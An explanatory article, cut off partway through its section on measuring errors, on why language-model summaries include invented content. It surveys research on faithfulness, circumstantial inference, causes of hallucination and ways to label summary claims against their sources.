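# Invented content in language-model summaries: why it appears and how to reduce it

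## What a summary may say: restatement, inference and invention

Automatic summarisation uses software to shorten a text while keeping its main information. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do much of this work. They summarise news articles, meetings, customer-service chats and conversations between doctors and patients. The summaries read well and are mostly accurate, but they sometimes include details that were not in the original, such as a cause, a family relationship or a reason for someone's request.

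Invented content means claims in a summary that the source does not support. Researchers usually call these claims hallucinations. The source is the text, conversation or record that the model summarises. A claim is the smallest statement in the summary that someone can check separately against the source.

A language model receives a single text, the prompt, that contains the source and an instruction to summarise it. The software splits this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then calculates, from all the text so far, how probable each possible next token is. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text, until it picks a token that marks the end. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) describes an early case in which a GPT model is given a document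 followed by a cue such as "TL;DR" and continues with a summary.

The source affects the summary only through the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word. The model has no separate step for looking up facts or checking finished sentences. The same calculation produces names from the source and names that merely fit the sentence, and the two look alike in the summary.

### Faithful and true

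A claim is faithful if the source supports it, and factual if it is true in the world. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a passage stating that water has a smell. In a summary of that passage, the claim "water is odorless" is factual but unfaithful. When a model accurately summarises an article that is wrong, the summary is faithful but not factual.

Maynez and colleagues found a less obvious case in a BBC article about the London mayoral election. The article did not give the year, but one model's summary and the BBC journalist's summary both put the election in 2016. The year was correct, but neither the model nor the journalist can have got it from the article.

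The same paper split invented content into two kinds, using terms that are still common. An intrinsic hallucination misuses material from the source, and an extrinsic one adds material from outside it. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) defines the terms slightly differently. Intrinsic content contradicts the source, while extrinsic content can be neither confirmed nor refuted from it. For example, if an article reports that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, a summary saying the regulator rejected it contains an intrinsic hallucination. A summary adding that China has begun trials of a COVID-19 vaccine contains an extrinsic one, because the article doesn't mention that subject.

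The two definitions mostly agree. One exception is "former London mayor Sadiq Khan", which Maynez and colleagues count as intrinsic because the name and the office both come from the article, although the article neither confirms nor contradicts that Khan had held the post. "Contradiction" and "addition" are clearer names for the survey's two categories.

Additions are the more common of the two. In the 2020 study, annotators read one-sentence summaries of 500 articles. More than 70% of the summaries contained invented content, most of it was additions, and over 90% of the additions were false. Models were far weaker then, so these rates are out of date, but additions were still the more common kind in a later study. In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025), annotators labeled 2,044 summary sentences from a mix of models. About 15% were unfaithful. Fabrications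 accounted for 12 of those 15 percentage points, and contradictions for the rest.

To test whether a source supports a claim, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) propose in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* putting "According to the source" in front of the claim and asking whether an ordinary reader would agree with the result. The claim first has to make sense by itself, so "he was 25" becomes "George Harrison was 25 when the album *Wonderwall Music* came out". If the source gives Harrison's birth date as February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968, the claim passes, even though the reader has to subtract one date from the other and assume that "his debut solo album" means Harrison's.

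So even the plain test lets some inference through. Ding and colleagues therefore grade support more finely:

- A sentence has explicit support when it follows from the source and every event, relation or state in it has an equivalent there.
- It has implicit support when it follows from the source but contains something with no such equivalent.
- It is "out-dependent" when it follows only with the help of outside knowledge. Their example is a golfer who, in the source, puts on a green jacket and, in the summary, wins the Masters.

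About 9% of the sentences were out-dependent. A reader who knows golf would accept the example, while another reader would mark it as invented. Such disagreements are one reason published error rates, most of which are counts of unsupported claims or sentences, can differ so much.

### One message and three summaries

Suppose that a user writes to an AI assistant: "How do I cancel my gym membership by email? I moved last month." Another program then summarises the exchange for whoever deals with the user next. Here are three summaries it might produce:

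1. The user asks how to cancel a gym membership by email and mentions having moved last month.
2. The user wants to cancel a gym membership by email because they moved last month.
3. The user dislikes their gym and wants to cancel the membership by email.

Summary 1 is a restatement, because either half is still true with "According to the message" in front of it. The word "mentions" matters too, since the program has only the user's report of a move. *DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues, 2026) treats the loss of such words as a separate error, "viewpoint distortion", in which the summary presents a speaker's statement as established fact. The paper reports this error in 20.8% of the summaries studied, and suggests that it does little harm in casual chat but more when a bank's client is talking to the bank's agent.

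The word "because" in summary 2 adds a claim about cause that isn't in the message, which only places two sentences side by side. Most people would still read the message that way because, as the philosopher Paul Grice explained, listeners expect a speaker's remarks to be relevant. Grice (1975) observes in *Logic and Conversation* that if someone supplies more information than the question needs, hearers may be misled into thinking that there is a point to it. The user didn't need to mention the move to ask about cancelling, so readers infer that it is the reason.

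It may not be. Perhaps the user moved to another city and can no longer call at the front desk, which would explain why they mention email but not why they are cancelling. Or perhaps the gym still has the old postal address and the user is worried about a final bill. The entry on *Paul Grice* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2005) explains that a speaker can cancel what a remark merely suggests without contradicting the remark, which gives us a handy check. The user could have added "that's not why I'm leaving, though" without contradicting the message, but "and I'm not asking about cancelling" would have contradicted it.

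A conclusion of this kind, plausible and hinted at but not stated, is a circumstantial inference. Summary 2 is also a case of inferred intent: a statement of what a person wanted, or why, that the person did not make. Intent is harder to check than most things, since often only the user knows the answer. (The similar-sounding "intent hallucination", a term from Hao, Yu and You (2025), in *Beyond Facts*, means that a model skips or misreads parts of the user's instructions, which is a different fault.)

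Nothing in the message supports summary 3, since people also leave gyms they like. But the message does not contradict it either, so under the old pair of terms summaries 2 and 3 both count as additions, even though only summary 2 is a reasonable guess.

Evaluators also disagree about summary 2. *AgenticSum* (2026), a system for summarising clinical text, uses the strictest rule and fails any statement that requires inference. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), which tests summaries of financial texts, has one error type for invented causes and another for conclusions that go beyond the text. Ramnath and colleagues also count an added reason as an error. In their example, which is very similar to the gym case, someone asks for a steak recipe and the summary adds "probably because they were hungry". By contrast, *LongNovel* (2026), a benchmark of novel summaries, accepts reasonable inference,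 simplified motives, and causes where the context is logically coherent. Summary 2 would probably pass under that rule.

All of these rules are defensible. A summary of a novel can hardly explain the plot without giving motives, while an invented cause in a summary of a financial report could lead investors to buy or sell. But because the rules differ, a hallucination rate is hard to interpret without knowing which rule it is based on.

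### What Ramprasad, Ferracane and Lipton found

The term "circumstantial inference" comes from *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization* (Ramprasad, Ferracane and Lipton, 2024). Most earlier studies of modern models had used news articles, but this one used conversations, in which people leave much more unsaid.

The conversations came from two public collections, SAMSum and DialogSum. SAMSum contains short chat messages about everyday matters, which linguists wrote for the collection. DialogSum contains real spoken dialogues. The researchers chose conversations that earlier studies had used to grade older systems, so that they could compare older and newer systems on the same material. The older systems included several versions of BART, a smaller model that researchers train specifically to summarise.

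Two newer models, GPT-4 (a June 2023 version) and Alpaca-13B (a small open model from Stanford), wrote new summaries. Both ran on default settings with the prompt "Generate a summary of the following dialogue snippet". The prompt included no examples and no instruction to keep to the conversation, so the results describe what the models did without such guidance.

Two linguists hired as fact-checkers then marked every part of a summary that misrepresented the conversation or lacked evidence in it. Their instructions exempted common knowledge and logical inferences. The two agreed fairly well on which words to mark, with an overlap score of 66.94%. One author, also a linguist, then sorted the marked passages by type of error. The paper gives no agreement figure for this sorting, so the split between error types rests on one person's judgement.

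About 23% of GPT-4's summaries contained at least one inconsistency, the lowest rate of any model in the comparison. Across all the newer models' summaries, the rate was over 30%. Earlier researchers had reported a rate of under 5% for GPT summaries of news.

The types of error had changed as well:

| Share of each group's errors | Newer models (GPT-4, Alpaca-13B) | Older model (BART) |
|---|---|---|
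| Circumstantial inference | about 38% | 1% |
| Logical error, such as events in the wrong order | 17% | over 50% |

These are shares of errors, not of summaries. The 38% does not mean that more than a third of summaries contained a circumstantial inference.

The best-known example is a chat between Greg and Betsy. Greg has to stay late at work and asks whether Betsy can pick up Johnny. Betsy has to work late too, and says that Tuesdays are Greg's days at the kindergarten. GPT-4's summary refers to "their son Johnny", though neither of them calls him their son. A couple who share the kindergarten run are very likely his parents, but they could be looking after a nephew or a foster child.

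In another chat, Peyton asks Cameron to bring a video game, and Cameron answers, "Honey, I am not having enough time to come home." The model's summary describes Peyton as a daughter, which Ramprasad and colleagues reasonably find plausible. But Greg also opens the first chat with "Hi, honey", and there he is addressing a partner. The same word led to two different family relationships in the summaries, which stated both as fact.

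The team first tested whether four established software detectors could catch these errors. Two generate questions and compare the answers given by the source and the summary. The other two use a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On summaries by the newer models, all four did no better than guessing, with a balanced accuracy between about 40% and 50%, where guessing scores 50%.

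Asking ChatGPT directly whether a summary was consistent with the conversation did better, at 60% to 62%. But the same method scored 72% to 73% on the older models' summaries, so the newer models' mistakes were harder to spot.

The researchers then built their own detector. For each type of error, it gives ChatGPT a separate prompt that defines the error and asks for the words that contain it. A second prompt asks for a rating from 1 to 5 of how well the conversation supports those words, and anything below 5 counts as an error. This method reached 70% on the newer models' summaries, and the paper reports a clear improvement, especially on circumstantial inferences. Locating the exact words remained difficult. The best version found about 31% of the passages the linguists had marked, and only about 36% of the passages it flagged were ones the linguists had marked.

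These results cover only two models, both from 2023. The version that Ramprasad and colleagues published at a conference in August 2024 calls the category "contextual inference" instead, so it helps to search the literature for both terms.

Later work suggests that the problem has changed more in size than in kind. Ding and colleagues found that about 6% of summary sentences from GPT-5, a 2025 model, were plainly unfaithful. A further 16% fell into their uncertain classes, which cover sentences that depend on outside knowledge or allow two readings. These classes differ somewhat from circumstantial inference, because no outside fact would prove that the gym user is leaving because of the move. Still, the result shows that unclear cases can outnumber plainly unfaithful ones in a strong model's summaries.

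Ramnath and colleagues used material closer to the gym example: 192 conversations between people and AI assistants. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, was instructed to summarise them faithfully, but 70.3% of its summaries contained at least one hallucination. Their list of errors is longer than the one in the 2024 study and includes turns in the wrong order, so the difference between 70% and 23% doesn't show that models have got worse. The location of the additions may matter more to someone setting up a summariser. Outside explanations and invented remarks mostly came at the end of the summary, where the model tended to add a closing comment of its own.

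Newer language models were also tested as judges, which decide whether a source supports the claims in a summary. On added explanations, such as the hungry steak-lover, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both reached a balanced accuracy of about 73%, which is well above guessing but still too low to rely on their verdicts alone.

### The case for allowing inferences

The main argument in favour comes from Grice's maxim of quantity, which is to give as much information as the exchange requires and no more. Greg and Betsy both know who Johnny is, so it would be odd for either of them to write "our son Johnny", and the other might wonder what was meant by it. The facts most obvious to the speakers are therefore the least likely to appear in the transcript. The reader of a summary usually doesn't know those facts and may need them to follow the story. Ramprasad and colleagues also make this point, and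 suggest that such inferences may be reasonable in everyday conversation.

Other researchers would allow more. Maynez and colleagues argue that additions are acceptable if they improve the summary and are true given the document and its background. For example, a good match report draws on the writer's understanding of the game. Bao and colleagues label invented content "benign" if common sense or world knowledge supports it and a reader would accept or even welcome it.

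The argument is more pressing in medicine. After a consultation, doctors write a SOAP note, which records what the patient reports, what the examination finds, the doctor's assessment, and the plan. The assessment is an inference. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026), by Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues at the clinical-software company Augnito, describes a patient who has burning pain after meals and has taken ibuprofen without food every day for six months. The doctor may never say "peptic ulcer" aloud, but a note that left it out as a working diagnosis would be a poor one.

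The Augnito team had a judge model check notes from 100 consultations under two sets of rules. When the judge accepted only what someone had explicitly said, the average hallucination rate was 35.2%. When it also accepted medically reasonable inferences, and could consult medical reference material, the rate fell to 9.1%. Human annotators found a rate of 10.4%.

Such a large drop from a change of rules shows that a strict rule can produce alarming figures for notes that clinicians would mostly accept. It does not show that the second judge was right, because the judge's average could match the humans' even if they flagged different claims. The company also has an interest in the lower figure.

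### The case against

The main argument on the other side also comes from work on clinical notes. *The Science of Confabulation Elimination* is a white paper from Abridge, which also sells software for clinical notes and employed two of the three people who wrote the 2024 study. It describes a consultation about continuing metformin and monitoring HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar. The resulting note mentions "diabetes", though nobody had used the word. Abridge presents this as a likely inference, and it would usually be right. But doctors also prescribe metformin for prediabetes and polycystic ovary syndrome.

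If the inference is wrong, the patient has a diagnosis on file that no doctor made, and the next doctor may treat it as settled. *Beyond Literal Summarization* supports inference but warns that an unsupported diagnosis can spread through the medical record and lead to dangerous decisions. Ramprasad and colleagues draw the same contrast, noting that a wrong guess that a patient has diabetes matters more than a wrong guess that two people are related.

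Grice only partly supports the case for allowing inference in summaries. Another of his maxims tells speakers not to say things for which they lack adequate evidence, and he recognised that this can clash with the demand to be informative. Greg and Betsy may leave out Johnny's parentage because they both know it. The summariser lacks that knowledge, so anything it adds about his parentage is a guess, and the reader often will not see the conversation.

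The argument from shared knowledge is even weaker for the gym message. The user and the assistant have no history together, so they share no facts that would make "I'm leaving because I moved" too obvious to write.

The phrase "their son Johnny" reads the same whether Greg called Johnny a son or the model inferred it. If the summary states an inference as fact, the reader can't tell how strong the evidence was, or that there was any doubt.

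People find it hard to consistently allow good inferences and exclude bad ones. In the study by Bao and colleagues, the annotators, most of them experts on the subject, reached an agreement of 0.75 when choosing between clearly fine and clearly bad summaries, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Agreement fell to 0.58 when the "questionable" and "benign" cases were included and there were three grades to choose from. This was after discussion; in the first round, when the annotators worked alone, agreement was sometimes as low as 0.

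### State it, label it or leave it out

The disagreement is mostly about the consequences of a wrong guess, which depend on who will use the summary and for what. Abridge's grading scheme is useful here because it separates how well the conversation supports a claim from how much harm the claim could do if nobody corrected it. An inference counts as reasonable only if other readings are highly unlikely and most clinicians would confidently draw the same conclusion. If another reading is also plausible, the inference is questionable, even if it sounds natural.

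From this one can get a working rule for any claim in a summary:

- **State it** if it passes the "according to the source" test. An inference may also go in as a plain statement if no other reading is likely and a mistake would cost next to nothing.
- **Label it as a guess** if it is plausible, the reader has a use for it, and the reader can check it before doing anything that depends on it. The label should come with the evidence.
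- **Leave it out** if nothing in the source points to it, if nobody needs it, or if a mistake could do serious harm and the reader is unlikely to check.

A summary of the gym message can safely state the request and the move, but the link between them is a guess. The summary should omit the link if it is for a support agent who only has to explain how to cancel. A team that studies why members leave might want it, worded as "possibly because of a recent move, which the user mentioned but did not give as the reason". Neither summary should say that the user dislikes the gym.

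The phrase "their son Johnny" is probably harmless in a digest of family messages, but not in a file for a custody hearing. Labeling it as a guess would be a poor remedy there, because a wrong guess about parentage can influence people even with "possibly" in front of it.

The writer can often avoid the choice by giving the evidence instead of the conclusion. "Greg and Betsy disagree about who will collect Johnny from kindergarten" loses very little. "Continue metformin and monitor HbA1c" gives a doctor nearly all the information that "diabetes" would, and leaves the diagnosis to them.

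## Why models add what the source never said

Anything that makes an unsupported word probable can put that word into a summary. Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, sort the influences by whether they arise in the training data, in the training process or while the model is writing, and note that they often act together. Five of them bear directly on summaries:

1. **Training examples that add facts.** The model learned from summaries containing details that their sources lacked. Experiments with older summarisers support this.
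2. **The typical story.** Where the source is silent, the model supplies what usually goes with the stated facts. Experiments on older summarisers show this too, and tests of newer models on other tasks point the same way.
3. **Rewards for answering.** Training and scoring favour an answer over "not stated". This is a theoretical argument about factual questions, and only part of it carries over to summaries.
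4. **Questions that presuppose an answer.** The instruction asks for something that the source doesn't contain. The evidence is indirect.
5. **Long or numerous sources.** Models make many errors here, but the main study found that adding documents barely changed the error rate.

### Training examples that add facts

XSum, a dataset widely used to train and test summarisers, pairs 226,711 BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. Each summary is the introduction that the journalist wrote for the article, and the rest of the article serves as the source. A journalist who gives someone's full name and job in the introduction has little reason to repeat them later, so the summary often contains facts that the source lacks.

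Training adjusts the model to make each word of the journalist's sentence more probable, given the article. If the sentence includes the year 2016 and the article does not, training still makes "2016" more probable. The model can only get such words right by drawing on something other than the article, and training rewards it for doing so.

Maynez and colleagues had three annotators check 500 of the journalists' sentences, and summaries by four models trained on XSum, against the articles. They counted a summary as containing invented content only if all three annotators marked the same word.

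| Share of summaries with | Journalists | Four models |
|---|---|---|
| Added material | 73.1% | 63.3% to 71.5% |
| Misused source material | 7.4% | 16.9% to 19.9% |
| Either fault | 76.9% | 73.1% to 79.3% |

These old figures suggest that the models learned from the journalists to add material, since they did so about as often. The journalists knew the story, so their additions were presumably true, but nearly all of the models' additions were false. The models had learned to supply a first name or a year but lacked the journalists' knowledge of the right one.

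The training examples can't explain everything in the table. The models misused source material more than twice as often as the journalists did, and Maynez and colleagues attribute this to a poor grasp of the document as a whole.

A similar rate of invented content in the training examples and the output doesn't prove that one caused the other. Changing the examples is a better test. *FEQA* (2020) compares models trained on XSum with models trained on CNN/DM, a news collection. The CNN/DM models were significantly more faithful, while two of the model designs made errors in more than half of their sentences when trained on XSum. But CNN/DM's summaries also lead models to copy most of their wording from the article, which leaves fewer chances for error, so the difference may not come only from invented content in the examples.

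Readers can trace some inventions to the training set by their wording. *Bias in News Summarization* (2023) reports that two models trained on XSum often began summaries with "In our series of letters from African-American journalists" and a columnist's name, whatever the article was about. This looks like a newspaper formula that the models learned along with the facts.

If bad examples teach a model to add unsupported claims, then training it on fully supported summaries should make it add fewer. A label-cleaning experiment, described in the section on reporting what a user wanted, tests this more directly. The same reasoning applies, with less evidence, to sample summaries in a prompt. Each sample should contain only claims that its own source supports. Outsiders can't inspect most of the summaries that current general-purpose models learned from, so the effect of bad examples on those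 models is harder to judge.

### The typical story

Associations learned in training also affect a model's choice of words, especially when the source leaves something unstated. For example, "their son" is a likely phrase in a summary of Greg and Betsy's chat about Johnny, even if the chat never says he is their child.

Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?*, tested this by swapping names. They took the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia biographies, each of which states the person's nationality, and changed only the name, replacing it with one from another country. One paragraph describes a former sprinter from France who won the French 100 metres title five times, and doesn't mention his birthplace or parents. When the researchers changed his name from Antoine Richard to Naoki Tsukahara, a BART model trained on XSum wrote that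 he "was born in Tokyo, Japan to a Japanese father and French mother".

The model replaced the nationality in the text with the one the name suggested in 27% of summaries with Asian names, 13% with European names, 4% with African names and 3% with names from the Americas. Only the name had changed, so it must have caused the error. The model might have remembered these people from Wikipedia, so the researchers repeated the test with names from another source. The pattern held, with rates of 32% for Vietnamese names and 2% for French ones.

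They also measured the associations directly. Before any training on summaries, they had BART fill in the country in "[Name] is a citizen of ...". The nationalities it predicted most accurately from a name alone were mostly the ones it later invented most often, with a rank correlation of about 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match.

When Ladhak and colleagues trained BART on CNN/DM and on *New York Times* summaries instead of XSum, the model invented fewer nationalities, but the correlation with its earlier guesses remained above 0.9. The training examples affected how often the model added a nationality, while its stored associations affected which one it added. Cleaner examples should therefore reduce invention without removing the stereotypes from the inventions that remain.

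*AdvSumm* (2025) targets the associations themselves with adversarial training, which exposes a model to deliberately altered inputs. The training lowered the rate for Asian names, but the rate rose slightly for a few pairs of countries.

For newer models, the evidence comes from tasks other than summarising. In *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026) studied illusory pattern perception, psychologists' term for seeing a connection that the evidence doesn't support. They gave three tasks adapted from psychology to nine models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, and to about 100 people per task.

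In the task closest to summarising, participants rated the connection between events that may or may not be related, on a scale from 1 to 7 with 4 labelled "uncertain". In one scenario, you monitor email use at your organisation and are up for promotion. The day before you meet your superiors, you notice a jump in emails between your boss and the coworker who sits next to you. You don't get the promotion. In the other, the families of three construction-company owners check into your spouse's bed and breakfast. All three companies later raise their prices, and your shares in one of them do well.

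People gave an average rating of 4.34, and the models 5.37. GPT-5.2 averaged 6.24. Only one model, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, was not significantly above 4.

The researchers then varied the evidence for four of the models. When the promotion decision came before the emails, and the price decisions before the visits, average ratings fell to about 2.6. When records showed that the coworker had influenced the decision and that the owners had agreed on prices, ratings rose to between 6.6 and 7. The models therefore distinguished weak evidence from strong, but GPT-5.2 rated the ambiguous version much closer to the proven one than to "uncertain".

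The models often filled the gap by treating closeness in time as evidence of a cause. About a fifth of the patterns in the small DeepSeek model's explanations involved rivalry, such as a claim that the coworker had been discussing ways to undermine the promotion. The scenario doesn't give the content of the emails, so the model inferred this intent.

In the other two tasks, participants read favourable and unfavourable statements about two animal communities or two companies, then chose one. The proportion of favourable statements was the same for both, but one had twice as many statements. People chose from the less-described community 46% of the time, and models 15%. For companies, the figures were 40% and 31%.

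These choices are weaker evidence than the ratings. Neither option was wrong, and a cautious person might prefer the group they know more about. Running one model 100 times is also more like asking one person 100 times than asking 100 people, so a slight preference could push nearly all the answers the same way.

A reader might reasonably suspect price-fixing when three competitors stay at the same guesthouse and then all raise their prices, so how the models' ratings compare with people's matters more than how far they are from 4. The question also suggested a connection by asking how strong it was. The experiment therefore shows that models accept a suggested link more readily than people do, but not that they would add one to a summary unprompted, as GPT-4 did with "their son Johnny" in the study by Ramprasad and colleagues.

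In *Exploring Causal Effect of Social Bias on Faithfulness Hallucinations*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a test closer to name-swapping on seven newer models. They wrote short scenes, changed only social attributes such as a character's sex or age, and asked multiple-choice questions about who did what. The models' errors varied significantly with whether a scene matched a stereotype, contradicted one or involved none. Every scene contained the correct answer, so stored associations can interfere even when the source is clear.

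If this account is right, invention should be most common where the facts nearly complete a familiar pattern, so family relationships, causes and motives are good places for a checker to start. Lowering the temperature also shouldn't help much, because the typical story may already be the most probable continuation. Asking for careful reasoning may help somewhat. When Mai and colleagues had the models reason step by step, the average rating of the ambiguous events fell, but it was still 11% higher than the human average.

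### What happens inside the model

Researchers have begun studying the model's internal activity for signs of this competition between source and memory. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) treats hallucination as a competition between faithful and unfaithful associations, where the stronger association determines what the model writes.

*Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (2025) offers some evidence that a model may read the source well and still write something else. The researchers trained a model to stay closer to the text it was given, then compared how strongly the original and retrained models favoured words from that text and words from stored knowledge. The retrained model relied more on the text and less on its memory. The researchers infer that the training mainly reduced the model's confidence in its memory and hardly changed its ability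 to process the text.

*Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization* (2026) describes summarisers in a similar way, as background to its own experiments. A translation model that hallucinates has often stopped using the source almost entirely, whereas a summariser often gives weight to the right words but infers more from them than they support. The phrase "because they moved" in the gym summary fits this description of summarisers.

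Experiments that change a model's internal activity give stronger evidence of what causes it to invent content than experiments that only observe that activity. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) studies models that answer from retrieved documents. A sparse autoencoder separates a model's internal activity into many features, each tending to respond to a recognisable kind of content. Some features became active just before the model wrote something unsupported, and changing their strength could change what it wrote. Others responded only during or after the unsupported words, too late to prevent them.

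Mai and colleagues used the same tool on three small open models. They recorded how internal activity changed when they prompted the model to consider other explanations and admit uncertainty. They then removed the prompt and added the main changes directly to the model's activity. The average rating of the ambiguous events fell from 5.94 to 4.48 in one model and from 5.12 to 4.04 in another, while response quality dropped by about 5%. So the tendency to connect events can be changed, at least in these models. But this method requires access to the model's internals, which customers of commercial models usually don't have.

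### Rewards for answering

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models invent content because of what training and testing reward. They discuss pretraining, when a model learns from a large body of text, separately from the later training that turns it into an assistant.

The pretraining part compares writing with a simpler task, which is to sort statements into valid and erroneous ones. Any language model can do this sorting: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above some threshold, and as an error otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that, roughly,

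error rate in generated text ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting

The full version subtracts two terms. One is small when possible errors far outnumber valid answers, and the other is small when the model's probabilities are well calibrated. The result holds even if the training text contains no mistakes. A model that can't tell valid statements from plausible errors will write some of the errors.

Birthdays are the standard example, because no pattern lets anyone work out a stranger's birthday. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the theory predicts that the pretrained model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

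Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most tests discourage it. They give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points more on average than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth gave partial credit, but its instructions could still rank "I don't know" below an answer with some invented content.

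Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold *t* in each question and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A model with a probability *p* of being right can then expect

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

points from answering, which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer costs nine points. A model that is 80% sure would lose one point on average by answering, so it should say that it doesn't know.

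The birthday result doesn't apply to summaries, because it concerns facts that the model has to remember, whereas a summariser has the source in front of it. The general inequality is more likely to apply. It allows for prompts, and Kalai and colleagues suggest counting a longer text as an error if it contains at least one falsehood. With "unsupported by the source" in place of "false", it would predict invention wherever supported and unsupported summaries are hard to tell apart. Judge models' modest scores on added explanations suggest that this is often the case. This is an analogy, though, since a judge model is not the sorter in the proof.

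Scoring gives a model a reason to guess in a summary only if it rewards extra detail. Someone who asks for a birthday gets either a date or nothing useful, but a summary of the gym message can leave out the reason for cancelling and still be complete.

Older scoring methods sometimes favoured less faithful summaries. ROUGE, long the standard measure, counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with one written by a person. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* notes that a summary with a large amount of invented content can still get a high ROUGE score. Maynez and colleagues found that ROUGE had a correlation of less than 0.2 with human judgements of faithfulness. They also took four models' summaries of each article and chose the one that a separate model scored as most likely to follow from the article. Compared with always using the best single model, this raised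 the share of faithful summaries from 26.9% to 31.5% but lowered the main ROUGE score from 38.4 to 35.9, so a developer choosing by ROUGE would have rejected the more faithful option.

Human ratings may have a similar effect. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that reward models, which predict human ratings during training, inherit the raters' preference for confident, fluent answers over hedged ones. "The user is cancelling because they moved" reads more smoothly than the two facts stated separately, but the paper's general argument doesn't establish whether raters prefer it in summaries.

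The scoring argument applies best when a summary has a fixed field such as "Reason for contact". Filling in the field resembles answering an exam question, with "not stated" in place of "I don't know". However, Kalai and colleagues exclude cases that depend on context outside the prompt and response, such as a question about phones from a user who meant landlines. A user's unstated motive also depends on such context, although a scorer can still check whether the source states it.

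Kalai and colleagues didn't train a model under the new scoring rules, so their explanation of why invention persists is plausible but unproven. For summaries, it implies that developers should give full credit for a correct "not stated" and penalise an unsupported reason more than a blank.

### Questions that presuppose an answer

The question "Why did the user want this?" implies that the user had a reason and that the record includes it. In most text, an answer follows a question like this, so a reason is a more likely continuation than "the message doesn't include a reason". Headings such as "Root cause" or "Customer's motivation" can have the same effect.

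In *From Single to Multi*, Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024) gave models sets of news articles or conversations and asked them to summarize a topic that fitted the general theme but didn't appear in the documents. The researchers told the models to write "No insights found" if nothing was relevant. GPT-3.5 Turbo still wrote a summary in as many as 79% of cases, and GPT-4o in up to 44%. Llama 3.1 70B did best, but even on news it correctly declined only about 71% of the time. The models declined less often as the number of documents grew.

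These are 2024 models, so the rates are out of date. The test also counted how often a model wrote a summary, not how much of it was invented, and some summaries may have contained real information about the wrong topic. Most importantly, the researchers didn't compare a neutral instruction with a presupposing one on the same documents, which would show how much the wording contributes. They did show that giving a model the option to decline doesn't guarantee that it will. In a smaller example, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

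If the presupposition causes the model to invent a reason, the prompt writer could fix this by removing it. They could have the model first check whether the user gave a reason, and state the reason only if the user did.

### Long or numerous sources

One would expect a model to invent more when it has more text to summarise, because it has more similar facts to confuse and more material to sift. Belem and colleagues tested this in their main experiment with five models and sets of two, three, four, five and ten documents. The documents were artificial news articles and conversations of about 750 words each, so the largest sets had roughly 7,500 words.

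Belem and colleagues tested models on documents that earlier researchers had each generated from a list of "insights", or pieces of information. They asked each model for a bulleted summary of one topic in the documents, and a judge model compared every bullet point with the insights on that topic. A bullet point counted as hallucinated if it matched none of those insights. By this measure, up to 45% of the content was hallucinated in summaries of news and up to 75% in summaries of conversations.

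Most of the failed points were not invented content as defined here. A point that the documents fully supported could still fail because it was off-topic or too general to match any insight. The researchers therefore checked more than 700 points by hand, using sets of two documents. In the news summaries, most errors were uninformative statements or failures to follow the instructions. Depending on the model and the task, fabrication accounted for 0% to 9% of the errors, and distorted details for about 9% to 37%. An error could fall into more than one category.

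The number of documents also affected error rates less than expected. As it rose from two to ten, most models' error rates changed by no more than about five percentage points, although Gemini 1.5 Flash's rose by up to ten. The main effect of longer input in this experiment was that summaries covered a smaller share of the relevant insights.

The task given to the models made more difference. When Belem and colleagues asked only for information that appeared in more than one document, the error rate rose by about 10 points for news and 4 for conversations. The models wrote shorter summaries but often included claims that only one document supported.

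Errors were more common towards the end of the summaries, whatever the number of documents. The first few points were an exception, because models sometimes opened with a broad remark that matched no insight. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash also often ended with one or two "takeaways". Ramnath and colleagues found added explanations at the end of summaries too, so it makes sense to check the closing lines more carefully than the middle.

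Belem and colleagues tried cutting the two-document summaries to their first five points. This improved a combined score for accuracy and completeness by only 0.4 to 2.5 percentage points. They suggest summarising each document separately and then combining the results, but did not test this.

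## Measuring how often a summariser invents

In the experiment by Belem and colleagues, most of the bullet points counted as hallucinated were vague or off-topic, not invented. A published hallucination rate like this doesn't measure how often a reader's own summariser invents content. Measuring that requires checking every claim in a sample of its summaries against the source. Software can do part of the checking, but people have to check some summaries by hand to learn how far to trust it.

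### Checking by hand

1. **Draw a random sample of real sources.** They should be the kind that the summariser will handle in use, including long and confusing ones. The prompt and settings should also be the usual ones.
2. **Split each summary into claims.** BN, Shing and colleagues (2025), in *Fact-Controlled Diagnosis of Hallucinations in Medical Text Summarization*, split "Patient is a 35-year-old male with hypertension" into three claims, about age, sex and diagnosis. The "because" in the gym summary is a separate claim too.
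3. **Label each claim against the source.** Four labels are usually enough: supported, inferred, contradicted and unsupported. Two people should label each summary separately, note the passage they relied on, and then discuss their disagreements.
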